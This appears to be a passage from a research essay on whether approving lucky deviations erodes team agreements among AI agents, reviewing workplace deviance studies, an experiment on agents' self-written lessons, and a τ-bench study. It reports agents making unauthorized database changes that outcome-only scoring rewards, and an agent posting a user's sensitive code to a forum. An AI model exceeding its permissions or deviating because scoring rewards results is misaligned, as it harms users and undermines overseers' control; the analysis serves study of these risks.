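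Workplace research describes cases closer to A's deliberate breach. Management scholars call it creative deviance when an employee keeps working on a new idea after a manager has ordered them to stop. Shukla and Kark (2020) open *Now You Do It, Now You Don't* with Brigadier General Daniel Gold, who defied Israel's defense establishment in 2005 by pushing ahead with the Iron Dome missile-defense system. The State Comptroller criticized the work for going ahead without full permission. The system later saved many lives, and Gold won the Israel Defense Prize in 2012.

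In Gold's case, one body recorded the breach and another rewarded the result, so the criticism stood despite the prize. Other officers may remember the prize better than the criticism. They are also less likely to hear about unauthorized projects that failed and wasted money, which makes defiance seem more likely to succeed than it is.

*Leaders' responses to creative deviance* (2016) examines what happens after an employee defies an order, using data on 226 manager-employee pairs at two advertising firms in China. It distinguishes five responses by managers: forgiving, rewarding, punishing, ignoring and manipulating. Forgiving and punishing influenced employees' later deviance, while rewarding, punishing and manipulating influenced their later creative performance.

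Of the five responses, rewarding is the closest to approving a lucky deviation, but the study links it to later performance and not to later deviance. This doesn't directly support the erosion argument. It is only weak evidence against it, because a study of two firms could miss an effect and because rewarding a good idea isn't the same as approving the disobedience.

In *Research on the Interactive Effects of Creation Incentive and Creation Constraint*, Kong, Xie and Dong surveyed, in three waves, 278 research and development employees at an electronics group in eastern China. Employees felt safer taking risks and were more likely to engage in creative deviance where the organization strongly encouraged new ideas, applied sanctions flexibly and avoided judging ideas too early. This gives some indirect support to the claim that people deviate more when they expect leniency, although a survey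 can't establish that leniency was the cause. The organization's leniency also didn't depend on whether the idea worked.

Studies of personal relationships disagree about whether forgiveness invites repeat offenses. In 2008 Harry Wallace, Julie Exline and Roy Baumeister reported that most people were less likely to offend again against someone who had forgiven them. James McNulty reported the opposite in 2010. Newlyweds in his study kept diaries for a week, and they were more likely to report bad behavior by their partner on the day after they had forgiven them than on the day after they had not.

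Neither result settles what ratification does, because these people forgave offenses without approving them, and the offenses had not turned out well for the victim. But the results make it unsafe to assume that leniency always encourages another breach or always prevents one.

### The lessons AI agents write after good and bad luck

Many AI agents now keep notes on what they learned from earlier tasks and read them before starting a new one. An agent that treats a lucky result as proof of a good method can pass that mistake on to later sessions through its notes. Nakayashiki (*Lessons from Luck*, 2026) tested this with 11 models in October 2026 and fixed the analysis before collecting the data.

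Nakayashiki created 256 fictional workplaces, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. In a log of the tools' last 180 to 365 runs, the better one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the result, either success or a temporary error unrelated to the tool's quality.

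A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it, using instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, the earlier run's result and one note, and chose which tool to call first. The note was the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice of tool with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. This produced 90,084 answers, including some from other versions of the test. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool.

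| What happened in the earlier run | With the lesson from that run | With the lesson from the opposite result | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed by bad luck | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded by good luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After one unlucky failure, the lesson led models to abandon the better tool in 11.6% of cases, even though their log showed that it was still better. This effect depended on the reported failure, since models that read the same lesson after a success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

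The lesson had most of its effect in workplaces where the log didn't indicate whether one failure made another more likely. The effect there was 18.1 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points where the log included a statement that failures were independent. Switching tools was clearly an error only in the second group, because in the first the failures could have been evidence that the tool had developed a fault.

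Models also differed widely. With the lesson from the unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. In one of its lessons, Opus wrote that a single failure was "expected variance".

Good luck had almost no effect. To measure it, Nakayashiki took the difference in worse-tool choices between a lucky success and a failure of the worse tool, and subtracted the same difference for models that had read an irrelevant fact:

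(0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 percentage points.

The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5 points, well below the 10-point limit Nakayashiki had set in advance for calling an effect small. The same calculation for bad luck gives 11.2 points.

On average, one lesson from one lucky success did not lead these models to repeat a poor choice when a reliable log contained evidence against it. The limit applies only to the lesson's extra effect after a success, and Nakayashiki warns that it does not show that such lessons are harmless. After a lucky success, for example, DeepSeek chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases when given the lesson and in none when given the irrelevant fact. The experiment also did not test agents that read many lessons from lucky successes or have no log to check them against.

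A, B and C would often have no such log. Teams can easily record how often each tool fails, but few record how often unannounced changes cause trouble. An agent that read "Changing the interface without notice doubled the program's speed" would have no record showing that the same gamble usually goes badly. Using the worse tool was also just a poor choice. It broke no promise, and no teammate approved it afterwards.

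The instructions may partly explain the difference between good and bad luck. ReasoningBank's instructions after a failure are to work out why the run failed and how to prevent another failure, which assumes something was wrong with the decision. The scripted agent also gave a reason when it chose the better tool but not when it chose the worse one, so a lesson-writer had less to praise after a lucky success. Nakayashiki did not test either explanation.

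Changing the instructions helped. Telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand cut the rate of worse-tool choices after bad luck from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both successes and failures, and inviting the model to say if nothing needed to change, cut the rate to 3.1%. Neither version worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4 stayed between 15% and 18% with both.

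The larger effect of bad luck suggests a danger that the erosion argument leaves out. A team can weaken an agreement by learning the wrong lesson from a member who kept it, as well as by approving a member who broke it. Suppose A gives proper notice of a change, waits for C's reply and misses a deadline. If A then writes a lesson that blames the delay on giving notice, it may skip the notice in its next session.

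### Scoring only the final result

Developers often evaluate agents by checking the end state of a task. This method passes every successful deviation because it doesn't check whether the agent was allowed to deviate.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) demonstrated this with three retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. The tasks were changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. The study added a permission that could lapse during the task but kept τ-bench's official scorer, which only compares the final database with the expected one. Five models each attempted every task once in each condition.

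In one condition, the permission ended just before the agent's first change to the database. The agents made unauthorized changes in 13 of 15 runs, and the scorer gave all 13 full credit. These agents had no sign that the permission had ended, so they did not deliberately break a rule.

In another condition, an agent that checked its permission received a notice that the permission had ended. Four of the models received this notice and correctly left the database alone. The scorer gave them no credit in any of their 12 runs because the database did not match the expected result, but it gave full marks to agents that exceeded their authority. The original tasks had no permission that could lapse, so the benchmark's designers had no reason to score whether agents respected one.

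This matters more if developers use such scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that score well. Suppose the permission ends partway through 10 of 100 tasks. One agent always finishes the job, while another checks its permission and stops when the permission has ended.

| | Score if only the result counts | Score if unauthorized changes get 0 and correct stops get 1 |
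|---|---|---|
| Agent that always finishes | 100 | 90 |
| Agent that checks and stops | 90 | 100 |

With the first scorer, training would favor the agent that ignores its permission. Santos-Grueiro scored finished runs but did not train models on them, so the experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be in practice.

Outcome-only scoring is a stronger form of approval than any B and C could give, for two reasons. First, if B and C ratify A's successful deviations, they can still sanction A when one fails. Outcome-only scoring gives a failed deviation the same score as an honest failure, so deviating carries no extra penalty. Second, training changes the model itself, so the effect carries over to every later session, even if the agent never reads a log of what happened. Training could therefore encourage deviations even in agents that last a single session and don't foresee how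 teammates will react.

A developer can avoid this by scoring conduct separately from task completion. Zhang and colleagues did this when they tested whether agents stay within their authority. For each task, they listed what counted as finishing it and which actions the user had not allowed, and they judged every run on both. In one run, a user had asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the correct fix but also posted the user's sensitive code on the forum. The run would have counted as a success if they had scored only the fix.

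For A's change, the first score would consist of the test results and the speed measurement. The second would record whether A notified B and C before changing the interface. A developer who trained storage agents on the first score alone would reward A's silence whenever it happened to do no harm.

### How to test ratification directly

None of these studies varied whether teammates approved of a lucky deviation in a team of language models. The studies of people mostly examine how they judge others or respond to leniency in general. Nakayashiki's models had no teammates, and nobody in the τ-bench runs had to decide whether to rely on the agent again.

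A direct test could use three coding agents that must each give notice before changing a shared interface. The researchers would script one unannounced change and decide at random whether it speeds up the program or breaks something. They would then give the teammates one of three messages to send: that the change was authorized after all, that the team is keeping the code but the missing notice was a breach, or only that the code has been merged. The team would then do more tasks, and a new agent that had seen only the log would join partway through.

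It would be useful to measure how often each agent gives notice afterward, how much time its teammates spend checking, and what the new agent does when it wants to change the interface. If the erosion argument is right, agents should give notice less often and teammates should check more often after the first message than after the second, even though the team keeps the same code and imposes no penalty in either case. If the two groups behave alike, keeping a lucky result without punishment may matter more than how the team describes it.
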